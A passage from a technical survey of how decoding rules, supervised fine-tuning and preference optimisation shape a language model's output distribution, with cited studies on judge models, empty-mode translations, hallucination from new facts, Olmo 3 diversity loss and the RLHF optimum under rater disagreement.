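The best answer under a model's distribution can still be poor if the distribution is wrong. Ordinary fine-tuning uses cross-entropy, which does not account for how far apart two numbers are. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025) point out in *TRACT* that when the correct score is 1, cross-entropy penalises probability on 5 no more than probability on 2. This would not matter with unlimited data and a perfect fit, because a model with the right distribution also has the right mean, but with limited data it can leave the model with large numerical errors.

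Regression-aware fine-tuning (RAFT), which Lukasik and others introduced in 2025, trains on the error of the mean itself. If p(y) is the model's probability for score y and y* is the correct score, the loss is

(Σ y p(y) − y*)².

After this training, the probabilities need not reflect how likely each score is, so their median or mode may mean very little. The loss is the same whether a model produces a mean of 3.05 by putting 95% on three and 5% on four, or by putting 48.75% on one and 51.25% on five. *REAL* (2026) describes a version of RAFT that adds the ordinary next-token loss, which should make the probabilities more like a forecast again.

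TRACT adds reasoning to this method for judge models, which are language models that score other models' responses. Chiang and colleagues first trained a model on explanations and scores from GPT-4. They then trained a fresh copy of the starting model on the original scores paired with explanations written by the first trained model. With Mistral-7B, the average correlation with the reference scores on four datasets was 0.650. Cross-entropy training with reasoning and standard decoding reached 0.557, and RAFT without reasoning reached 0.623. Taking the mean from the original Mistral model without fine-tuning gave 0.247. Correlation measures whether scores rise and fall together, so it would not penalize a judge that scored every response one point too high.

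In *RELISH*, Su and Lease (2026) attached a small network to a frozen language model and trained the network to make predictions from the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally while reading) instead of its probabilities. They compared this with the earlier methods on six datasets covering sentence similarity, translation quality and code quality, using four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

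| Method | Average correlation | Average error, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, standard decoding | 0.550 | 25.1% |
| Prompting, RAIL | 0.560 | 25.5% |
| Cross-entropy fine-tuning, standard decoding | 0.572 | 18.9% |
| Cross-entropy fine-tuning, RAIL | 0.618 | 17.9% |
| RAFT | 0.661 | 15.7% |
| RELISH | 0.729 | 12.6% |

Without training, RAIL slightly increased the error, so the gains on PaLM-2 did not carry over to these models and tasks. Training affected the error much more than the decoding rule did. RELISH did best overall, but RAFT was better with fewer than 256 training examples. RELISH uses the Huber loss, which is squared for small errors and linear for large ones, so its ideal answer is a compromise between the mean and the median. It doesn't provide a distribution, so a user can't compute any other summary from its output.

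### Why the mean helps a judge

A judge model can decide which of two responses is better by scoring each separately and comparing the scores. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the judge's most probable score with the mean of its score distribution. The tests used four judge models and two collections of human preferences, RewardBench and MT-Bench, and also included prompts that showed both responses at once. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

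On RewardBench, when the judges scored each response from 1 to 9 without reasoning first, using the mean score instead of the most probable one raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%. Nearly all of the improvement came from breaking ties. The most probable scores were equal for 17% of GPT-4o's pairs and 35% of Llama's, and a tie counted as half correct. The mean scores ranked those pairs correctly 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. Breaking ties therefore added 0.17 × (72 − 50) = 3.7 points of GPT-4o's 4.0-point gain and 0.35 × (69 − 50) = 6.7 points of Llama's 7.1-point gain.

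The result is therefore weaker evidence about the centre of the distribution than it first appears. When Wang and colleagues rounded the mean to a whole number, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 85.2%, close to the 84.6% they got with the median. When they instead adjusted the mean downwards for the risk of a low score, accuracy was 88.4%, slightly better than with the ordinary mean. Several summaries preserve the small differences that a judge needs to rank responses.

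Reasoning before scoring often made these judges worse. When they gave separate scores and Wang and colleagues used the mean of the score distribution, accuracy was higher without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. For Llama on RewardBench, reasoning cut the distribution's average standard deviation from 10% of the scale to 6%, and the accuracy of the mean fell from 79.3% to 72.7%. This is probably because a written explanation commits the judge to one view of the response, so the distribution no longer includes scores that another explanation might have led to. Averaging over several explanations would restore some of those scores. Chiang and colleagues mention this option for TRACT but normally use one explanation. TRACT's better results with reasoning don't contradict those of Wang and colleagues, who did not train their judges to score after an explanation.

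### Reading the summaries from hidden states

Sampling is slow when a number takes several tokens to write. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, asked whether a model's hidden states contain the mean, median and quantiles of its predictive distribution before it writes the first digit. They gave Llama-2-7B artificial series of numbers to continue and drew 100 samples of the next number for each series. Then they trained probes, small networks that take the hidden states as input, to predict summaries of those samples.

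For series with values between −1 and 1, the probes for the mean and the median both had an average squared error of 0.006, compared with 0.035 for guessing the average of the input series. The quantile probes, trained with the tilted loss, gave 90% intervals that contained about 91% of the model's samples. These results show that the probes describe the model's distribution well, but not that the distribution predicts the next number in the series accurately. Measured against the actual next number, the model's sampled mean and median had squared errors of about 0.055, compared with 0.067 for its greedy answer. The probe for the mean was about as accurate as averaging 20 to 25 samples.

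The probes were less reliable on unfamiliar data. Probes trained only on artificial series gave 90% intervals that contained 68% of the model's samples on real series, such as numbers of births or airline passengers. Training on other real datasets raised this to 82%.

The probes also predicted the greedy answer less accurately, with an error of 0.015. Greedy decoding chooses one digit at a time, and the result depends on how the number breaks into tokens. Piskorz and colleagues suspect the error was higher because this process does not directly summarize the distribution over numbers.

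### The most probable string and the most probable meaning

The same problem affects text. Suppose the first token of an answer is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A has two equally likely continuations that mean the same thing, and B has only one continuation. Greedy decoding starts with A and returns a string with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The most probable string starts with B and has probability 0.4. The most probable meaning is the one shared by the two A strings, which have a combined probability of 0.6.

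Greedy decoding misses the most probable string here but happens to produce the most probable meaning. If A's two continuations meant different things, B would give both the most probable string and the most probable meaning, so greedy decoding would miss them.

Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several of the most probable partial texts at each step. It was the standard method in neural machine translation, where researchers assumed that a more probable string would generally be a better translation.

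### Translation models that preferred to write nothing

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, tested this assumption by finding the most probable translation exactly. Each added token makes a string less probable, so they could discard any partial translation already less probable than the best complete one found so far. They ran this search on 2,169 English sentences with an English-to-German model.

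Greedy decoding missed the most probable translation for 73.6% of the sentences, and beam search with ten partial translations missed it for 57.7%. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation, were 29.3 for greedy decoding, 30.3 for beam search and 2.1 for the exact search. Greedy decoding and beam search scored well partly because they often missed the most probable translation.

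An empty translation can be the most probable one because a string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a good translation has 30 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.8, the whole translation has a probability of 0.8³⁰, or about 0.0012. An empty translation needs only the token that ends the text. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.002 at the start, the empty translation is more probable than the good one, even though sampling from the model would produce a non-empty translation 99.8% of the time. The effect is strongest for long sentences, and the most probable translation was empty for almost every source sentence of more than 40 tokens.

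Stahlberg and Byrne considered this a serious failure of the model. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blamed the decision to look for the mode. They sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence from models that translated between English and either German, Sinhala or Nepali. On text like the training data, 7% to 29% of the sentences, depending on the language pair, had at least one empty translation among their samples, and usually only one. The samples also matched human translations reasonably well in length and word choice, while beam search produced shorter translations that differed more from the training data. On this view, the model had learned a fairly good distribution, but its mode was a rare event and not representative of the rest.

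Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, replied that bad modes can have a simple cause and a remedy. Suppose a task has N equally likely good answers, but a fraction ε of the training examples instead contain one of ten equally likely bad answers. A perfectly trained model gives each good answer a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad one ε/10. The ε needed to make a bad answer the mode shrinks as N grows. With 20 good answers, ε must exceed 1/3. With 2¹⁰⁰, which might be reasonable for the abstract of a scientific paper, ε need only exceed about 8 × 10⁻³⁰.

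This fits what they found in larger models. The most probable response, or mode, of LLaMA-7B, a base model, was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions fine-tuned to respond to instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. When LLaMA's mode was not empty, the instruction usually asked for a fact with a single answer. The instructions that still had an empty mode in the fine-tuned models were generally more open-ended.

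Yoshida and colleagues then searched for the most probable output of a given length. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the empty translation had a probability of about 0.04%. The most probable 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", was about a fifth as probable. When the length was sufficient, the outputs found this way were nearly always fluent. Stahlberg and Byrne had seen a hint of this earlier, when they fixed the length to that of the human translation. Exact search then scored 37.9 on a subset of their sentences, slightly above beam search at 37.0.

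The reply shows that very probable text is not bad in general, but its exact searches covered at most 12 tokens, and someone has to decide which outputs to exclude. For LLaMA, whose bad outputs also included repetitions of the prompt, Yoshida and colleagues guided an approximate search with a classifier trained on another model's quality scores. Human raters preferred the results to ordinary beam search 55% to 31%, with the rest tied. The answer is then the mode of a distribution the developer has restricted, so it partly reflects the developer's idea of a good answer. In his later thesis, *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), Yoshida agrees with Eikema and Aziz that one should judge a model by its whole distribution, but he is more interested in why bad modes occur and whether search can avoid them.

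### Temperature as sharpening

Sampling has the opposite weakness. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a model of 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of a spelling error. The most probable story has no errors, but a sampled story has ten on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. Lowering the temperature makes errors rarer. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If each word has one correct and one incorrect spelling, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the chance of an error in each word from 10% to about 1.2%, and 29% of sampled stories have no errors.

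As T approaches zero, all the probability goes to the most likely option. Lowering the temperature therefore makes a sampled answer more likely to be the mode, and it can change the other summaries too. In the star example, one star has a probability of 0.35 at temperature 1, 0.44 at 0.5 and 0.56 at 0.25. The mean drops from 3.05 to 2.88 and then 2.48. The median stays at 4 until the temperature falls below one third, when it drops to 1. The sharpening that Lukasik and colleagues used would have changed the median here by three stars. They acknowledge that sharpening may be unnecessary if the model's probabilities are accurate, but they found it useful with imperfect probabilities and only a few samples.

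Temperature acts on one token at a time, which matters for longer answers. In the example with A and B, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of starting with A from 0.60 to 0.69. The B string drops from 0.40 to 0.31, although it is the most probable string. If we sharpened the probabilities of the three complete strings instead, B would rise to 0.47. The same difference explains why a low temperature doesn't produce many empty translations. The end-of-text token is unlikely to come first, so a low temperature makes an empty translation even less likely, whereas sharpening complete strings would favour the empty translation whenever it was the mode.

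### Choosing the answer most like the others

A mean of several sentences has no obvious definition, but we can still ask which sentence would have the lowest expected loss. Minimum Bayes risk decoding does this with a utility function u(y, h), which measures how good answer h would be if y were the correct one. The best answer is the h with the highest average utility over the model's distribution. Nobody can check every possible sentence, so in practice the method draws a set of samples, compares each one with all the samples, and returns the one with the highest average. With S samples,

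score(h) = (1/S) × [u(y₁, h) + … + u(y_S, h)].

The choice of utility determines the summary. In the A and B example, the method returns the B string if only exact matches count, and an A string if any wording with the same meaning counts. For translation, *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) notes that researchers typically use strong measures of sentence similarity, such as BLEURT and COMET. An empty translation resembles almost none of the other samples, so it scores badly even when every sample is different.

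Eikema and Aziz tried this with 30 samples per sentence, using METEOR, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference translation, as the utility. On the test sets for Sinhala and Nepali, which had little training data, their method averaged a METEOR score of 26.0, compared with 24.3 for beam search and 21.8 for a single random sample. For German, beam search scored higher, 37.1 to 34.4. They used METEOR both to choose the translations and to grade them, which gives their method an advantage that a human reader might not notice. Still, the Sinhala and Nepali results show that a distribution with a nearly useless mode can contain enough information to choose a decent translation.

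Thirty samples require about 900 comparisons, and the method can only return an answer that the model happened to sample. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) avoids this limit by converting responses into a structure suited to the task, where a formula or an efficient calculation can often find the best answer directly. RAIL does the same for numbers. In the star example, it would return 3.05 under squared error. A method limited to sampled ratings would return 3 if 3 was among them, because 3 is the whole number with the smallest expected squared error, even though the model assigns it a probability of only 5%.

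A model that was certain of three stars would give the same answer, but its expected squared error would be zero, while this model's is 2.75. In *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) sample from several versions of a model, choose the answer with the highest average utility across all of them, and use that answer's expected risk to decide when the system should decline to answer.

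## Supervised fine-tuning in Olmo 3: copying answers that others chose

A decoding rule chooses an answer from a finished model's distribution. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a similar choice is made before training starts, because each example response is one answer that a person or another model gave. Training with cross-entropy then moves the model towards the distribution of these answers.

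### Two groups of a hundred demonstrators

Suppose 100 people answer a question that has two possible answers, A and B. Each thinks A is right with probability 0.6 and writes down a best guess, so all 100 answer A. A model that also gave A a probability of 0.6 would have an average logarithmic penalty of 0.51 on these examples. A model that gave A a probability of 1 would have a penalty of zero, so training favours certainty even though none of the 100 people was certain.

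In a second group, 60 people are sure of A and 40 are sure of B. The model with the lowest penalty gives A a probability of 0.6. This number comes from disagreement between people who are each sure of their answer, though it looks like doubt. A third group could produce the same data if all 100 people believed A with probability 0.6 and answered at random in that proportion. We couldn't tell the second and third groups apart from their responses alone. Since people's guesses often fall between matching and maximising, real data may lie between the first group and the third.

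Wagner and Abend express the general case as a sum over decision rules:

p(y | x) = Σ p(f | x) × [f(x) = y].

Here f is a rule a demonstrator might use to answer question x, and the bracket is 1 if the rule gives y and 0 otherwise. The demonstrators' probabilities affect the data only through these rules. If every demonstrator writes the answer they think is most likely, the data show which answer they chose but not how likely they thought it was.

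A 60/40 split is also a poor guide to the chance that A is right. If 100 people each have a 60% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. But if the 60 who chose A all read the same inaccurate website, the majority may well be wrong. Wagner and Abend cite a survey in which about 10% of American adults said that the Earth is flat. A model that copied the population's answers would give that answer in roughly one conversation in ten, perhaps with complete confidence.

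So a model can match its SFT data exactly and still have a narrow distribution. Wagner and Abend suggest that this may explain some mode collapse, where a model concentrates on one or a few answers when it should produce several. The model trained on the first group is calibrated in one sense, because it correctly predicts what the demonstrators would write. But if A is right on only 60% of such questions, the model is overconfident in A's correctness by 40 percentage points.

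### When the demonstrators know more than the model

Demonstrators may also know facts that the model never learned. Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, argued that a model trained to copy them will guess the missing facts and then act as though it knew them. If h is the missing fact, the model's best imitation is

P(answer) = Σ P(answer | h) × P(h).

Sampling from this is the same as drawing h from the model's prior beliefs and then answering like someone who had looked it up.

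A demonstrator with a biographical dictionary might answer every question about a painter's birth with an exact date, while the model knows only that a certain painter was born in the 1950s. The model's penalty is lowest if it spreads its probability evenly over all the dates in that decade, about 3,650 of them, so it isn't overconfident about any one date. But it gives almost no probability to "I don't know", because no demonstrator ever wrote that. Somebody who asks once will almost certainly get an exact date, which has about one chance in 3,650 of being right. Gao also describes the opposite case, in which the model knows more than the demonstrator and copies questions that it doesn't need to ask.

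In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (March 2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues tested a version of this idea. They expected a model to learn a single "blind guess" for everything unfamiliar, which would be the mix of answers with the lowest total loss over the unfamiliar training examples. Under cross-entropy, that is the mix of answers those examples contain. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, and in one version half the answers to unfamiliar questions were B and half were C. As new questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C. When the training answers were spread evenly over A to D, the predictions moved towards an even split over all four.

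Kang and colleagues then trained models on trivia. When the unfamiliar training questions had "I don't know" as their answer, the model gave that answer more often on unfamiliar test questions. Another model was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but they weren't linked to unfamiliar questions, and it gave that answer equally often on familiar and unfamiliar ones. The "I don't know" answers therefore have to be paired with questions that this particular model can't answer, and a demonstrator usually doesn't know which those are.

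Two months later, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, reported a further problem, that teaching a model new facts made it worse at recalling old ones. They used Google's PaLM 2-S and short factual questions, and classed a fact as unknown if the base model never produced it in greedy or sampled answers under ten different prompts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer with facts it already knew. The unknown examples did little harm if training stopped after five to ten passes through the data, when accuracy on separate questions peaked. After 50 passes the model had memorised them, and accuracy fell in proportion to their number. When all the examples were unknown, accuracy on facts that the base model had known very well fell from 95.6% at the early stop to 55.8% after 50 passes.

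They also tried replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know". The table shows the results as shares of all test questions when half the training examples were unknown.

| Answer given in the unknown examples | Passes through the data | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct fact | 5–10 | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| The correct fact | 50 | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 5–10 | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
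| "I don't know" | 50 | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

Wrong answers fell by more than half. There were also fewer right answers, because the model also declined some questions it would otherwise have got right.

Researchers disagree about why learning new facts makes a model less accurate on facts it already knew. Gekhman and colleagues thought the model had learned a habit of giving answers that its own knowledge didn't support. Part of their evidence was that training on one kind of question ("Where is this place?") also reduced accuracy on others ("Who founded this company?"). In April 2026, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues tested this explanation against others in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They first reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, where accuracy on known facts fell by about 15 percentage points. Then they made up places and taught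 a model which real country each one was in. Some places had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", and the rest had random codes. If a habit of unsupported answering were the cause, accuracy should have fallen about equally in both cases. But with a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the names were lifelike and by at most 4 when they were codes.

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the new facts interfere with similar facts already stored in the model. With 10,000 facts, the loss on old facts rose steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as they made the names more lifelike. They also reduced this loss with a method that resembles the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. After one pass through the known facts, they saved a copy of the model and penalised later departures from the copy's output probabilities. The loss on old facts shrank from about 15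 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as it did without the penalty.

This is good evidence about forgetting, but it doesn't weaken Gao's argument or the results of Kang and colleagues. Kaplan and colleagues count only wrong answers to questions the model used to get right, and the painter's birthday was never in the model. The "I don't know" result fits either explanation, because a model that learns to decline isn't storing new facts that could interfere with old ones.

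Other work suggests that the damage happens early. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), fine-tuning on new individuals quickly reduced recall of individuals from pretraining, while the new facts took longer to learn. Mixing old facts into the new data only partly helped. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) notes that earlier studies mostly used short factual questions and mixed several types of knowledge. It is less clear how far the results apply to long answers, although Kaplan and colleagues found a smaller loss, of 7.4 points, after training on ordinary instructions.

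### Three ways of training Olmo 3

In current practice the demonstrators are often other language models. Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is useful for studying what this does, because its developers released the training data and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 of these checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters and all descended from the same base model. Besides the base model itself, they belong to three lineages:

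- **Think** has three checkpoints, one each after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The SFT data were about 2.3 million responses with written-out reasoning, from just two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
- **Instruct** also has three checkpoints and the same order of stages. Its SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint and used about 2.2 million examples from more varied sources, including several versions of GPT, without the reasoning.
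- **RL-Zero** has six checkpoints. The developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with different versions for mathematics, code, instruction following and general tasks.

Karouzos and colleagues gave each model 15 tasks covering summaries, code, reasoning, instructions, stories and contested opinions. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and removed any reasoning before comparing the answers.

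They used four measures of diversity. The main one, semantic diversity, is the average cosine distance between the answers' embeddings (lists of numbers meant to capture meaning) over all 120 pairs. It is 0 if all 16 answers are identical, 15/120 (about 0.13) if 15 are identical and one is unrelated, and 64/120 (about 0.53) if they form two unrelated groups of eight identical answers. The Vendi score uses the same embeddings to estimate the number of distinct answers, from 1 to 16. A third measure counts distinct words and phrases, adjusted for length. The last uses a classifier to judge whether answers imply or contradict one another, with values above 1 when contradictions dominate.

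Semantic diversity averaged 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for the final Think model, and 0.11 for the final Instruct model. The average Vendi score was 3.4 for the base model and about 1.8 for the final models. This table shows where the drop happened, in percentages of the base model's diversity.

| Lineage | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
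|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | No SFT | No DPO | −7 | 93 |

Think lost most of its diversity while learning to copy two teachers, as one would expect if those teachers gave similar answers. DeepSeek-R1 had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so its responses were the choices of a model rewarded for good answers, like the best guesses of the first 100 demonstrators. However, Karouzos and colleagues measured only the Olmo models, so showing that the SFT model copied its data faithfully would also require 16 answers from each teacher to the same prompts.

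The −38 in the Instruct row is relative to the base model, but Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint. That checkpoint had kept only 38% of the base model's diversity, and this second round of SFT raised the figure to 62%. Diversity increased on 13 of the 15 tasks, all except the instruction sets IFEval and WildBench. This is strong evidence that SFT doesn't always narrow a model's answers. It is also what we should expect from cross-entropy training when the new data are more varied than the model's current answers.

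DPO then removed 23 points from Instruct but only 4 from Think, probably because Think had little left to lose. These are averages, and some tasks differed greatly from them. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Instruct gained 21 points at DPO and lost 37 at reinforcement learning. RL-Zero kept most of the base model's variety but also many of its weaknesses. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct, and a judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

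These comparisons can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the data. Think and Instruct differ in their teachers, tasks, response formats and starting checkpoints, and no version of Olmo 3 was trained on Think's data with Instruct's procedure, or the reverse. Karouzos and colleagues say only that the place where diversity falls "co-varies" with the data. Their advice to use more than two teachers is reasonable, but the final figures of 38% and 34% give little reason to expect that broader SFT data will preserve diversity through the later stages.

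The result also depends on how diversity is measured. On story prompts, Think's wording became more varied, with its score rising from 0.23 to 0.80, but its stories became more alike in content, with semantic diversity falling from 0.54 to 0.20. The judge preferred Think's stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons. On prompts about contested opinions, Think kept only 22% of the base model's semantic diversity, although its answers still contradicted one another slightly more often than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether those contradictions reflected different points of view or incoherence.

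### Fewer mistakes or fewer kinds of right answer

A model that stops making mistakes will usually give less varied answers, and the variety lost this way isn't worth keeping. To separate this effect from other losses of diversity, Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, first among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones, for prompts with at least two correct answers. If diversity falls just as much among the correct answers, removing mistakes can't explain the loss.

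On GSM8K, for example, diversity among all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.078 in the final Instruct model, a drop of 0.094. Among correct answers it fell by 0.061, or 65% as much. The same calculation for all six tasks gives:

| Task | Drop among all answers | Drop among correct answers | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 0.195 | 0.178 | 91% |
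| MATH algebra | 0.089 | 0.062 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.094 | 0.061 | 65% |
| MBPP (code) | 0.222 | 0.138 | 62% |
| MATH geometry | 0.097 | 0.058 | 60% |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.318 | 0.032 | 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues' own summary shows a similar pattern for most tasks, but its 38% share for MBPP doesn't match their published scores. The HumanEval result is the least certain because the base model seldom solved those problems. Its correct answers come from a small and presumably easy subset, while Instruct's come from nearly all the problems.

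On the mathematics tasks, all the correct answers to a question reach the same result and so belong to one semantic class. Narrowing among these answers changes how the model explains the solution but not the distribution over final results. That distribution also changed during fine-tuning, however. The base model was right on 56% of the GSM8K problems with a single answer and on 80% when Karouzos and colleagues took the most common of its 16 answers. After Think's SFT stage, the figures were about 92% and 93%. The base model's single answer often differed from its most common one, but after fine-tuning a single answer was nearly as accurate as a majority vote.

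Voting only helps when the most common answer is right. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, the final Think model scored 8.6% with a single answer and 6.9% with a vote.

### Suppressing the reasoning

The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the reasoning might be making all 16 answers more alike. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning section into the prompt, which made the models answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and by 32 on HumanEval and MATH geometry. Semantic diversity stayed low on most tasks, and on GSM8K it went only from 0.051 to 0.052. The researchers conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights and that switching off the reasoning doesn't undo it.

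Their results for summaries don't fit this conclusion. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts, the final Think model's diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323 when it answered without reasoning, close to the base model's 0.353. Diversity also more than doubled on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. But the summaries got much worse. The judge preferred 38% of the TL;DR summaries written with reasoning to the reference versions, but only 13% of those written without it. Some of the extra diversity may therefore come from differences among bad summaries, and this task has no comparison limited to correct answers.

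Even the GSM8K result is less clear than it looks. Without reasoning, the final Think model was right about 75% of the time with one answer and 83% with a majority vote. With reasoning, the vote added less than half a point. A vote can only help if the answers disagree, so the model's final answers must have varied more without reasoning, even though semantic diversity hardly changed. The embeddings probably didn't capture this because solutions with nearly the same wording and subject can end in different numbers.

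For the same reason, none of the four measures shows how strongly a model favours one answer over another. If a model responded to every request with "A is 60% likely and B is 40% likely", its 16 answers would be identical and its semantic diversity would be zero, but each answer would include the uncertainty that the first 100 demonstrators left out.

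## Preference optimisation when raters disagree

Suppose 60 people are sure the answer is A and 40 are sure it is B. Supervised fine-tuning on their answers produces a model that answers A 60% of the time. If a developer instead shows both answers to the same people, asks which is better, and trains the model on their choices, A wins 60 comparisons and loses 40, because people pick the answer they believe in. With common training settings, the model that best meets this training objective answers A at least 98% of the time.

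### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF starts by turning comparisons into a numerical reward. Developers usually do this with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer y a reward r(y) and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

Only the difference between the two rewards matters, and it equals the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A. A reward model, usually a language model adapted to output one number, learns the rewards by minimising the logarithmic penalty on the raters' choices. With enough comparisons, its predictions match the 60% rate at which raters prefer A, so r(A) − r(B) = log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

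The next step trains the language model to earn a high reward without moving far from the reference model. If q(y) is the reference model's probability for an answer and p(y) is the trained model's, training tries to maximise

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)].

The first sum is the expected reward and the second is the KL divergence. To find the best p, define a distribution

g(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

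where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective leaves

β log Z − β Σ p(y) log[p(y)/g(y)].

The first term doesn't depend on p. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between p and g, which is zero when they match and positive otherwise. The optimum is therefore g, in which each answer's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β).

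### Sixty raters against forty

If the reference model gives A and B 50% each, the odds of A at the optimum are exp(0.405/β), which is 1.5 to the power 1/β. At β = 1 the odds are 1.5 and A gets 60%. At β = 0.1 the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and A gets 98%. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general formula for two answers, and report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The formula gives these probabilities for A:

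| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | Over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |

The value β = 1 reproduces the raters' shares only because Bradley–Terry rewards are logarithms of odds. If a developer doubled every reward, β would have to be 2 to give 60% again.

Whether 98% is a bad result depends on why the raters split. The 52% row might describe two synonyms, with nobody strongly preferring either, and a model with β = 0.01 would then use one of them almost every time for no good reason. But if A really is better and 40% of the raters were careless, concentrating on A corrects their mistakes, much as a majority vote would. Slocum and colleagues mention that raters disagree on 37% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of preferences between chatbot replies, and that much of this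 disagreement may be noise. The formula cannot separate noise from real differences of opinion, because both produce the same 60/40 data.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that the optimum gives some probability to every answer the reference model might give, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. This is only technically true, since the answer that a fifth of the raters prefer has a probability of about one in a million in the 80% row at β = 0.1.

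More preference data doesn't solve the problem either. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measure diversity by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. This is 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% for a 60/40 distribution and 97% for the optimum at β = 0.1. They prove that a model's chance of a match differs from its target's by at most the square root of the KL divergence between target and model. Supervised fine-tuning on enough of the raters' own answers therefore brings the chance close to 52%, whereas more preference data brings it closer to 97%.

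Losses of diversity in real models are less regular than this. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kirk and others in which RLHF made summaries less varied but did not meaningfully change the variety of responses to instructions. In Olmo 3, DPO removed 23 points of the base model's diversity from one lineage and 4 from another.

### What the favoured answer summarises

As β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the answer with the highest reward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this preference collapse, a term from Xiao and others. What that answer reveals about the model's beliefs depends on how the raters treat mistakes.

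In the earlier example, a model guesses how many stars a reviewer gave, assigning probabilities of 0.35, 0.05, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.25 to one to five stars. If raters know the true number and score the guess, training can only favour the guess with the highest average reward over all the possibilities, because the model can't tell from the review which number is right. As before, that guess is 1 (the mode) if the raters reward only exact guesses, 4 (the median) if they subtract points in proportion to the error, and 3 (the whole number closest to the mean) if they subtract the squared error. If they mostly reward a pleasant tone, the best answer may be unrelated to the mode, median or mean.

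The variety of the model's answers also changes meaning. Under squared error, if the mean is μ, the expected reward for guessing x is −(x − μ)² minus the variance, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. If the reference model treats all numbers alike and fractions are allowed, the optimum is proportional to exp(−(x − μ)²/β), a bell curve around the mean with variance β/2. Its width depends only on β, so after this training, a model that is certain of three stars and one that is divided between one and five would give equally varied answers. Sampling many answers would therefore measure the developer's choice of β rather than the model's uncertainty.

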